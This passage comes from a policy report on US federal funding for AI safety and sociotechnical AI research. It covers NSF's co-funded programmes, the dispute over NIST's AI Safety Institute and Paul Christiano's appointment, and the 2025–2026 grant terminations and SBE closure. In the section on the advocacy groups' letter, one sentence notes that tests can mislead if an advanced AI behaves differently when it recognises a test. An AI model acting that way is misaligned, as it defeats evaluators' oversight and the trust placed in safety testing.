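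Supporters of the campaign replied that some waste was acceptable if NSF also paid for some good research and made the subject respectable among academics. One suggested asking NSF to fund a much narrower topic, such as the internal workings of neural networks, so that applicants could not just relabel their existing work.

The doubters were largely right about who would get the money. The programme's researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems (machines run by software, such as cars and power grids), according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). But the report also describes autonomous systems and robotics as the programme's original motive, so NSF probably wanted researchers of this kind from the start.

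NSF required a precise definition of safety and a way of testing it, which would have made it difficult to simply relabel old work. Engineers in these fields also have long experience of preventing accidents, so they may be better prepared for the problem than the doubters assumed.

To widen the group, the workshop's organisers invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. One of the four discussion groups dealt with attacks on AI agents and language models, although NSF's call had excluded research on adversaries. The participants wanted people who study how humans interact with AI to help find out what guarantees users need in different settings. Such collaboration would bring the field closer to sociotechnical research.

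*Science of Safe AI* also gives a reason for public funding that applies to both present and future harms. Companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, which leaves a gap for universities to fill. Its authors depend on such funding, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the reasoning is standard economics, and it is probably easier to defend than ranking harms by when they occur.

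### How much a co-funder shapes the agenda

NSF's staff chose the winners in all three programmes. The partners differed in how much they could see.

| | Fairness in AI | ReDDDoT | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could partners observe the reviews?** | No | They did not plan to | Yes |
| **Could they see proposals?** | No | Relevant information on those under consideration | Yes |
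| **Could they see reviewers' comments?** | No | Yes, without names | Yes, without names |
| **How did their money reach researchers?** | Directly from Amazon | Through NSF | Through NSF |

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had the most access. NSF also agreed to send them the projects' annual and final reports, though it barred their employees from taking part in any proposal. This access was a smaller advantage than a vote on the winners, but some applicants may have written partly with the donors' interests in mind because they knew a major private donor might be reading. The donors also got an early view of researchers they might want to fund themselves.

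A partner probably has more influence earlier, when it and NSF agree on a subject. If NSF paid the other $15 million of the programme, Open Philanthropy's $5 million came with three times as much public money. A supporter who publicised the call wrote that it followed a year of negotiation and would not have been possible without the private contribution. If that is right, the contribution directed NSF's money towards AI safety. But NSF might have funded the subject anyway, in which case the donors only made the programme a third larger. The supporter had reason to give the donors generous credit, and nobody outside the negotiations can say what NSF would have done alone.

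Even on the first interpretation, the effect on NSF as a whole was small. The programme was worth about $10 million a year, roughly 1.4 per cent of the $700 million NSF now spends on AI annually. Fairness in AI was smaller, at up to $20 million over three years. A partner could therefore create a new subject area with little effect on the rest of the budget.

NSF and academics, in turn, influenced how donors' money was spent. Open Philanthropy gave its money to reduce risks from advanced AI, but after NSF wrote the call and academics reviewed the proposals, much of it went to work on cars, robots and power systems. This resembles the "mutual enlistment" between military funders and university researchers. A donor with one specific question would do better to fund research on it directly, as Good Ventures did at Harvard.

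Amazon's case is different because the company had a commercial interest in the results. The call could suit Amazon without the company seeing any proposals, because both it and NSF wanted AI that people would accept and use. That shared aim would also make it hard to tell which of them wanted to favour technical remedies over asking whether to use AI at all.

NSF has also archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems after two rounds of proposals, although the longest grants from the second round can run until about 2028. None of the three partnerships became a permanent programme, which is a serious weakness for sociotechnical researchers who want to track AI systems over several years.

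## The 2023–2024 dispute over NIST's AI Safety Institute

Open Philanthropy's money, which was helping to pay for NSF's safety grants, also became an issue at NIST. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced a new NIST unit, the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models. Over the next five months, six members of Congress, 21 advocacy groups and some of NIST's own staff objected to parts of the plan. The advocacy groups wrote to the government with a version of the argument that sociotechnical research should come before long-horizon risk work.

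### A broad mandate and a small budget

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, which gave NIST new tasks with short deadlines. Two days later, during a summit on AI safety in Britain, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced NIST's AI Safety Institute. The institute would lead federal work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would also develop standards for testing models and provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts".

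The last phrase could include present harms. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed reducing algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks. In a speech in London the same day, Vice President Harris (2023) asked whether it was not "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted AI safety to cover threats to individuals as well as to humanity.

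Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a narrower job for the institute, which was to evaluate known and emerging risks of "frontier" models, the most capable ones (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*). Simple hiring software would fit Harris's description, but probably not Raimondo's.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Congress also cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent. In written answers to the House Science Committee, NIST (2024) put the loss to its research account at $33 million. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that the agency froze hiring and reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers.

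NIST's budget request for 2025 included $50 million for AI. The agency planned to spend $40.1 million of it, about 80%, on the institute and $9.9 million on its laboratories, one of which ran ARIA.

### The House committee's letter

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Three were Republicans (committee chair Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three were Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee). All six led the committee or one of its subcommittees, so NIST could not easily ignore them.

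Much of their letter was about evidence. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved in response to criticism from experts, according to excerpts in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They also complained that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They expected NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and asked for a briefing on how it would use the money.

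The lawmakers warned NIST not to rush, writing that good tests of trustworthiness could take years to develop, even before anyone considered how different industries use the systems. The point about industry use is sociotechnical, but the lawmakers used it to argue for patience rather than for studying different harms.

POLITICO's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reported what prompted the letter. On November 2, according to Lucas's spokesperson, NIST personnel told committee staff that the agency planned to give research grants to two outside groups. There was no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11.

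The lawmakers did not name the groups. Two anonymous sources told POLITICO that one was the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. POLITICO also counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, among the effective altruists. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, and many give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

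In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. A RAND spokesperson replied in POLITICO's updated story that the report had been peer reviewed as part of RAND's usual quality checks. Both statements could be true, because RAND manages the review of its own reports, while a journal's editors choose reviewers for other people's papers.

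NIST told POLITICO that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". It would not say whether its staff had told the committee about RAND.

Nobody seems to have reported an award from the institute to RAND since then. The letter may have prevented one, but so may the budget. In 2024 NIST proposed cutting grants and similar awards by $12.3 million, mostly from money for awards it had not yet made. When RAND commented on the institute's draft guidance that year, it paid for the work with gifts from its supporters, according to *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*.

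### What the advocacy groups asked for

On March 18, 2024, 21 organisations wrote to Raimondo. The letter listed contacts at Data & Society and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the AI Now Institute and Consumer Reports also signed. Some signatories already worked with the institute through its consortium, which any interested organisation could apply to join. CDT had joined in February, and one of its staff had spoken at the launch.

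The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future begins with how we address algorithmic* (2024) contains three requests that are easy to confuse.

They wanted NIST to apply sociotechnical methods to every kind of harm, and cited the papers by Selbst et al. and Weidinger et al. Their example was cybersecurity, where the habits of the people around a system can matter as much as flaws in the software. This request does not favour present harms over future ones. Data & Society had made a similar case to NIST a month earlier in its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024).

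They also asked NIST to keep to "sound measurement science". They called the evidence on existential risk "in many ways speculative" and quoted the House members' complaint about self-referential research. But the lawmakers had criticised the quality of a field's research and had not asked NIST to study something else.

Finally, they wanted the institute to deal with "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as advanced AI. They listed harms that researchers and journalists had documented, including racially biased medical answers, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and an arrest after a false facial-recognition match. They wrote that NIST should have enough staff and money for this work too.

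The signatories accepted that novel risks deserved "some attention" and did not ask NIST to do less long-horizon work. They wrote that work on current harms "need not detract" from NIST's mandate to explore future ones. But they recognised that budget cuts might force "hard choices", and did not want work on novel risks to come at the expense of work on existing harms. Long-horizon work would then absorb more of any cuts. In effect, they asked NIST to favour work on existing harms when money was short, which is less than the full priority argument would give that work.

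The signatories' main reason was that methods for dealing with today's harms are "evergreen" and would help with tomorrow's as well. This differs from the argument's fourth premise, that a public dollar achieves more on present harms. If the signatories are right, NIST would have to choose between present and future harms less often. Their claim is plausible for testing before release, since red teamers can look for biased answers or for help with a weapon. It is less plausible for repairing harm afterwards, because some catastrophes may be irreparable. A test can also mislead if an advanced system behaves differently when it recognises the test. The signatories gave no example of a method that researchers had developed for a present harm and then used to catch a novel one.

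### Paul Christiano's appointment

Earlier in March, VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff members and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop the technique of training them with human feedback. He also had ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that people should prioritize humanity's long-term future. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he had spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom in a podcast the previous year.

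The staff feared that these associations could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff, reportedly on Raimondo's orders.

VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources, did not say how many people objected, and reported threats of resignation but no resignations. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director for comment but published no replies.

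The Department of Commerce's only public answer seems to be its April 16 announcement of the appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In it, Raimondo called Christiano and four other appointees "the best in their fields". As head of AI safety, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. The department did not address the complaints about his views or how it had hired him.

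The other appointments gave the leadership a broader range of expertise than the dispute suggested. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, would lead work with civil society groups. Mark Latonero had worked on the AI RMF, and Adam Russell had a doctorate in social anthropology.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can still run a fair test. If Christiano's team found that a model could help a novice make a weapon, a sceptic with access to the model could repeat the experiment. Christiano's views were more likely to affect which tests the institute ran first than the results, and staff could reasonably worry about that. But the executive order already required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so he could not have set the agenda alone.

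### The case for testing advanced models

Christiano's defenders began with the same point. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. Kaushik thought the order's deadlines made quick hiring necessary. He also understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy about evaluating "hypothetical risks", and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove away some of the best of them.

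The broader argument was that companies kept releasing more capable models, and the government needed its own way to test what they could do. Few officials had experience with such tests. NIST told the House committee that it had to recruit AI experts and build tools, datasets and testbeds. Christiano was one of the few people with relevant experience, since he had started a project to evaluate frontier models independently of their developers.

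Three of the six House critics accepted much of this. In February 2024, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren joined a request for $10 million for the institute, partly to hire experts in red teaming and in evaluating what models can do (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

The defenders also had an answer to the objection, from one of POLITICO's anonymous sources, that people concerned with existential risk had no benchmarks. NIST's job is to develop measurements, so a lack of them is a reason to involve it. Testers can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack without waiting for a catastrophe, though they will not learn from this how likely a catastrophe is. This argument supports setting up a testing unit, but it does not establish how much of NIST's AI budget the unit should get or justify awarding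 grants without a competition.

On April 23 more than 80 organisations signed a letter asking Senate appropriators to fund NIST's AI request in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). They were an unusual mix that included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as two groups that work on catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Seven of the 21 groups that had written to Raimondo five weeks earlier also signed, including the ACLU, CDT and Public Citizen. Supporting a larger budget was easier for both sides than agreeing on how to divide it would have been.

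### How the institute's work compared with the fears

The institute published a vision document in May 2024 and, in July, its first draft guidance, on how developers can prevent deliberate misuse of powerful models. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Department of Commerce reported that by the autumn the institute had tested one advanced model before release and its consortium had about 280 members.

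As far as anyone has reported, the closed awards that House members feared did not happen. In September NIST (2024) gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University through an existing research grant programme, although that money supported a different part of the agency. The institute also released its guidance as a draft for public comment, much as NIST had done with the AI RMF. Lucas had praised that open approach in his May statement, *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), and asked NIST to continue it. He also repeated his warning about haste and worried that the new AI duties would distract NIST from its core programmes. Secrecy remained a problem with the company agreements, because outsiders cannot repeat tests on unreleased models.

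The advocacy groups had more reason to feel vindicated. The institute's first guidance, access agreements and model test were all about advanced AI. Descriptions of its job had also narrowed. Schumer's announcement in March repeated the founding list of tasks almost word for word, but ended at emerging risks, omitting "known impacts". In August NIST described the institute's purpose as addressing "the risks posed by advanced AI systems".

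Even so, NIST as a whole continued sociotechnical research. It launched ARIA in May 2024 to support the institute's testing, and the Carnegie Mellon centre was to study fairness and accountability, among other subjects. "Harm to individuals and communities" also remained among the risks NIST wanted the institute to cover in 2025. The institute's work in 2024 therefore shows which risks it took up first, but not that research on present harms lost funding as a result, especially as NIST's research budget was shrinking anyway.

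### Complaints about procedure and about subject matter

Critics often combined several complaints, but a person can accept one and reject another. Two hypothetical cases help separate them. In the first, NIST gives a university a grant, without inviting other applicants, to study bias in hiring software. In the second, it holds an open competition for research on loss of control over AI, with outside experts as reviewers.

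| Complaint | Closed grant on hiring bias | Open competition on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **NIST held no competition** | Applies | Does not apply |
| **The recipient has an interested funder** | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the winner |
| **The research is weak** | Depends on the study | Depends on the proposals |
| **NIST is neglecting present harms** | Does not apply | May apply |

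The strongest complaint about the planned awards was that they lacked competition. NIST did not deny telling committee staff about the awards, and it knew how to invite applications, since it had opened its consortium to all interested organisations. Skipping competition would have been a fault whatever the research subject, so the complaint does not show that research on catastrophic risk is less valuable.

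The complaint about funders is harder to judge. Unlike Amazon in the NSF programme on fairness, Open Philanthropy had no AI product to protect, but it did have a firm view of which risks mattered. It has continued to support RAND, and says it later gave $6 million to RAND's centre on technology and security, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Some researchers suspected that effective altruists wanted to distract regulators from existing harms or weaken competitors of the leading AI companies. POLITICO reported the suspicion without evidence that anyone had such a plan. An open competition and a public list of each applicant's funders would address much of the problem, and NIST could apply both to sociotechnical researchers too.

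By late 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. A unit that depends on companies for access to their models has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whichever harms it studies.

Some of the critics later defended the institute. When it faced possible elimination in February 2025, CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told Fortune (2025) that it played a "basic, commonsense role" in coordinating work the whole industry needed. In January 2026, Obernolte praised the plan to have the institute's renamed successor, CAISI, evaluate frontier models, according to Government Executive (2026).

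The disagreement about subject matter has lasted longer than the one about the awards. In March 2026, 18 civil society groups commented on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models with automated benchmarks. According to EPIC (2026), they welcomed consistent standards but wanted explicit civil rights requirements and separate benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending.

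## Cuts and changed priorities in 2025 and 2026

The critics and defenders of the AI Safety Institute disagreed about how NIST should divide its attention between present harms and catastrophic risks. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, sociotechnical researchers worried about whether the government would keep funding some of their subjects at all. NSF cancelled more than 1,600 grants across many fields and later began to close SBE, the directorate that funds most of its social science. NIST kept its unit for testing advanced models but renamed it and narrowed its job. Some of these changes targeted subjects that sociotechnical researchers study, while others would have done as much harm to researchers in unrelated fields such as physics.

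### The terminations of 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF published a new statement of its priorities and announced that it would end grants that did not fit them. These included grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation, according to *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025), a notice from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. NSF also returned approved but unsigned proposals to its programme officers for a second look.

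Two of the new rules matter most for AI research. NSF would no longer support projects whose impact was "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics" (NTD, *16 States File Lawsuit Against National Science Foundation for Ending DEI Support*). It would also stop funding research that aimed to combat misinformation if people could use the results to restrict lawful speech.

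The first rule could exclude studies of discrimination by AI systems, and the second could exclude studies of false information, but neither affects research on lost jobs. NSF might reject a proposal to study why hiring managers pass over women with career gaps under the first rule. The team could reply that a better hiring process helps every applicant, and its chances would then depend on how NSF's staff interpret the word "limited".

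NSF cancelled about 430 grants worth $328 million in the first round, according to a spreadsheet described in Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, counted 402 grants and $233 million in savings. The sums may differ because researchers had already spent part of the money. The cancelled grants included many projects to widen access to science education, as well as work on deepfake detection, election security and advancing AI.

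Normally, NSF's programme officers evaluate a grant before the agency ends it, and the researcher can appeal. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE staff, who had arrived on April 14, were responsible for the cancellations and had bypassed that process. The sources were anonymous and NSF declined to comment. But a local branch of the NSF employees' union also complained publicly that the officers who managed the grants could not see how the agency chose which ones to cancel.

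NSF went on to cancel many more. When the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and other groups sued the agency in June, AERA counted over 1,660 terminated grants, with obligations of over $1 billion. That sum is about a ninth of NSF's yearly budget, although the grants ran over several years. Almost half came from the STEM Education Directorate, which funds research on how people learn science and mathematics, and just under a fifth came from SBE.

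SBE is among the smallest of NSF's eight directorates, so a fifth of the terminations was far more than its share. The losses in education research also matter because the education directorate, which lost the most grants, is an obvious source of funding for better trials of AI in schools.

These totals group grants by directorate rather than by subject, so they do not show how many were about the effects of AI. SBE's share is a poor substitute because NSF's computer science directorate also funds studies of people and AI, and much of what SBE funds has nothing to do with AI. Outsiders could search NSF's public list of awards for the cancelled projects, but the union branch said DOGE planned to remove those projects from the list.

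Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for a project on AI literacy, meaning what people need to know to use AI sensibly. On April 23, 2025, five days after NSF published its priorities, President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education, including AI literacy. Fiesler's case suggests that the cancellations did not follow the administration's own aims very closely. Another Nextgov/FCW source made the same complaint about grants for science education. TRAILS, however, kept its much larger award.

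### Who got the money back

Whether a researcher recovered a cancelled NSF grant has depended largely on where she works. Suppose NSF cancelled two identical grants on bias in hiring software, one at Berkeley and one at a private university in Chicago, because they concerned diversity. The Berkeley researcher would have had her money back since the summer of 2025, at least for now, while the Chicago researcher would probably still be waiting.

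The difference comes from a class action that researchers at the University of California filed on June 4, 2025. *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a timeline by Farella, one of their law firms, reports that on June 23 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate grants across the university while the case continued. She thought the researchers were likely to win.

The government appealed, and in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals left the main part of her order in place. The judges held that the terminations based on diversity probably violated the First Amendment because they were meant to suppress views the government disagreed with, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). But they reversed the part that had protected researchers whose grants the agencies ended by form letter.

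In July 2026 the researchers' lawyers reported that NSF and four other agencies had agreed to a set of facts to avoid having to hand over internal documents and testimony. The agencies accepted that they chose to end grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", and that they did not move the money to other grant programmes. They did not accept that this was illegal, and in August the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision. NSF has promised not to cancel the same grants again while the Supreme Court considers the case.

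Researchers elsewhere have done less well. AERA's suit, in Washington, D.C., challenged the terminations as a whole, but Judge Jia Cobb refused to order reinstatement on September 10, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. She thought the claims about past terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears demands for money from the government. She also doubted the plaintiffs' constitutional arguments, which were about Congress's control of spending and fair procedure. The plaintiffs did not make the free-speech argument that succeeded in California, so the two courts did not disagree about it.

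Judge Cobb let the case continue, however, ruling in March 2026 that NSF must answer the claim that its change of priorities broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily (Bloomberg Law, *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics*, 2026). Other researchers are still filing suits. *CSU System Researchers Sue Trump Administration Over Grant Cancellations* (Blake, 2026) describes one filed at the end of October by three professors at California State University, a separate system that the University of California case does not cover. They say NSF ended their grants after Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published a report.

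Reinstatement also can't repair some of the damage. A team studying how people use a particular chatbot can't recover the months it missed, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

### Two budget requests and the closing of SBE

The terminations ended existing grants, and the administration also tried to cut NSF's future budget. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for a cut of about 55 per cent. Congress instead appropriated $8.75 billion, 3.4 per cent less than in 2024, according to Granted AI. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) found the same pattern over a longer period. Widder argued that NSF had lost standing with the White House but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". He has spent his career advocating for NSF, though he also criticised the agency and its supporters.

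Congress also tried to protect SBE in particular. The report accompanying NSF's January 2026 appropriation directed the agency not to cut SBE's budget by more than 5 per cent. Such reports explain how Congress expects an agency to spend its money, but they are not part of the law.

In April 2026 the administration published its request for fiscal 2027, which again proposed cutting NSF by more than half and gave SBE nothing. Within hours, on April 3, NSF's leaders told staff that they intended to close the directorate. FABBS's *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026) reports that NSF then cancelled the panels of outside experts due to review SBE proposals, told permanent employees that it would move them to other directorates, and encouraged academics on temporary assignment to prepare to return to their universities. It says grants would survive if they fitted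 the administration's priorities, "such as in behavioral and cognitive science".

For decades, Congress has set NSF's total budget by law and mostly left the division among fields to the agency's scientists, as Juliane Baron, the director of FABBS, explained in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026). This arrangement was meant to keep politicians out of scientific decisions, but it also let NSF's leaders drop a whole directorate based on a budget request that Congress had not approved. Wendy Naus, who runs the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), acknowledged that NSF probably has some authority to do so but said it was ignoring what Congress wanted.

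Applicants saw the effects in August. On August 17, NSF announced 12 calls for "foundational research", worth over $1.5 billion. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) notes that the calls covered every directorate except SBE and STEM Education. On August 25, NSF opened its main graduate fellowship competition without SBE. It also removed several fields from the eligibility list, including communications, cultural anthropology, political science, public policy, and law and social science.

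Many people who study AI in use work in those fields. An anthropology student who wanted to spend a year watching recruiters work with the hiring program could not apply for a fellowship in her own field, while a student who wanted to build a better version of the program could. Because the fellowship pays for training, in a few years there would be a shortage of people who know how to do such studies.

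An NSF spokesperson told McMurray that the agency was doing "prudent planning" for the president's 2027 agenda, and that "the SBE Directorate has not been shut down". The directorate did still exist, but a former SBE programme director, speaking anonymously, said that NSF had frozen hiring and was not replacing programme directors when their terms ended. Even if Congress provided money, SBE would have too few people to write a call for proposals and handle the applications quickly.

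A team could still send a sociotechnical proposal to another directorate, such as computer science, but it might face the same demand for computational innovation that applicants to Fairness in AI faced. The former programme director also expected applications to be less likely to reach a reviewer with the right expertise after NSF broke up SBE. A computer scientist might consider a proposal to watch recruiters for a year weak because it contains no new algorithm.

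On November 9, 2026, FABBS, two other scientific societies and two researchers sued to stop the closure. They called it a unilateral decision that breached the Administrative Procedure Act (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). They also say NSF should have consulted the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. According to their complaint, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026), NSF has reassigned nearly all of SBE's permanent staff. SBE has provided nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in its fields, so other agencies could not easily replace it.

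In early December, Congress still had not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, so it had neither accepted nor rejected the request to give SBE no money. A temporary spending law was due to expire on December 11, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. If Congress rejects the request but again puts the instruction only in a report, NSF could respond as it did in 2026. To protect SBE more firmly, Congress would have to specify a sum for it in the law itself.

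### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST's changes were less drastic, but unlike NSF's they were specifically about AI. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the agreement for the AI Safety Institute's outside partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new job was to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to test commercial models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

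Both sides of the earlier dispute could object to parts of this change. CAISI's new description moved further from the everyday harms that concerned the advocacy groups. For people worried about loss of control, the word "safety" was gone, and the listed dangers mostly involved humans misusing AI. But CAISI continued to test advanced models.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave NIST a more specific instruction to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not list fairness or bias testing for removal, and NIST's duties on bias under the 2020 Act still apply. NIST could therefore follow the plan and still publish a method for testing the hiring program, although staff may be reluctant to start work that resembles what the White House wants removed.

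The Action Plan also called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Department's research agency with CAISI and NSF as partners. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had partly covered these technical subjects, and researchers on catastrophic risk have long wanted more money for them. Among present harms, the plan singled out the effect of AI on jobs and proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study it. The administration was therefore willing to fund studies of employment, but not much of the research on discrimination or false information.

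In the same month, President Trump signed an order to keep the government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Enforcing the order requires measuring how a model treats political subjects. The covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues is one way to learn whether a slanted chatbot changes anyone's mind, so the order gives the government a reason to want at least one kind of sociotechnical research.

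### The June 2026 order on security

On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is almost entirely about cybersecurity. Federal agencies must strengthen their defences, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and government can share and fix software flaws that AI helps to find.

For the most capable models the order sets up three steps:

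1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models. NIST has only a small role in them. Its director helps advise on the design of the test and the framework, but the NSA does not have to consult the director about individual models. The order does not mention CAISI.

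Secrecy makes sense for a test that might teach people how to attack a computer network, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the results. Only a few agencies and companies will be able to reanalyze the scores from a classified benchmark, unlike the published scores from the ARIA pilot, which anyone can reanalyze.

One short provision of the order gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programmes had funds that could go to applicants developing AI that detects software flaws. The money would come from existing programmes, which the order does not name, so Congress would not need to appropriate more. The order does not mention discrimination or loss of control. It deals with a danger that already exists, AI that helps criminals and foreign states break into computers.

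### "Super intelligence" in federal usage

The order of September 29, 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", had no direct effect on research budgets. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order, which requires agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Trump said he made the change because today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence and "artificial" undersells them.

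The order gives "super intelligence" the same definition that the 2020 Act gives artificial intelligence. The hiring program and the hospital algorithm therefore both count as "super intelligence" in federal documents, although researchers on catastrophic risk use nearly the same word only for superhuman systems.

Most of NSF's spending on "super intelligence" goes to ordinary AI research, but a member of Congress who reads about it might reasonably think that the agency is building superhuman machines or guarding against them. Anyone who tracks spending over time will also have to search for both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence". On NSF's web page, the link to "Find funding in SI" still runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

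Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella found that when the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence," half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, predicted that Congress would do the same.

NSF still promises on its web page to support research on AI's effects on society. Economists and sociologists would be well suited to do much of that research, but SBE, the directorate that employs specialists to judge their proposals, has no open call for foundational research.

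### Cuts aimed at this research and cuts to all science

Most of these changes had wider targets than sociotechnical AI research, so it would be misleading to describe them all as an attack on the field.

| Change | What it applied to | Effect on sociotechnical AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminations of 2025** | Diversity, misinformation and some other subjects, in any field | Threatened studies of discrimination and false information |
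| **Requested cuts of more than half** | Nearly everything NSF funds | Much the same threat as to physics or biology |
| **Closing SBE** | All social, behavioural and economic science | Removes calls and reviewers suited to studies of people |
| **Changes at NIST** | AI only | Shifted attention from fairness towards security |

Only the last row is specifically about AI, and it has the least evidence of lost money. Nobody seems to have decided to stop the study of AI in use as such. A study of how well doctors work with a diagnostic program would not break either of NSF's rules about research topics, and it could fit the administration's wish for Americans to adopt AI faster.

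The general cuts have also done less harm than the budget requests suggested. Congress left NSF with 96.6 per cent of its 2024 budget, and the agency had $1.5 billion to offer other fields when it chose not to issue calls for SBE, so a general shortage of money does not explain that choice. The rules about subjects and the closing of SBE have therefore mattered more to sociotechnical researchers than the size of NSF's budget.

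On May 2, 2025, NSF announced a 15 per cent limit on universities' overhead costs. The limit also belongs with the general cuts, because it would affect a laboratory full of expensive equipment at least as much as a team that interviews recruiters. The 16 states that sued over the new priorities challenged the limit in the same lawsuit.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' replies

The administration gave three main reasons for changing what it funds. The first is neutrality between groups. Taxpayers of every background pay for NSF, so on this view its grants should aim to benefit all Americans and not favour some by race or sex. NSF expressed the same idea when it said it would award grants on merit, competition and equal opportunity, a statement DOGE repeated on its website.

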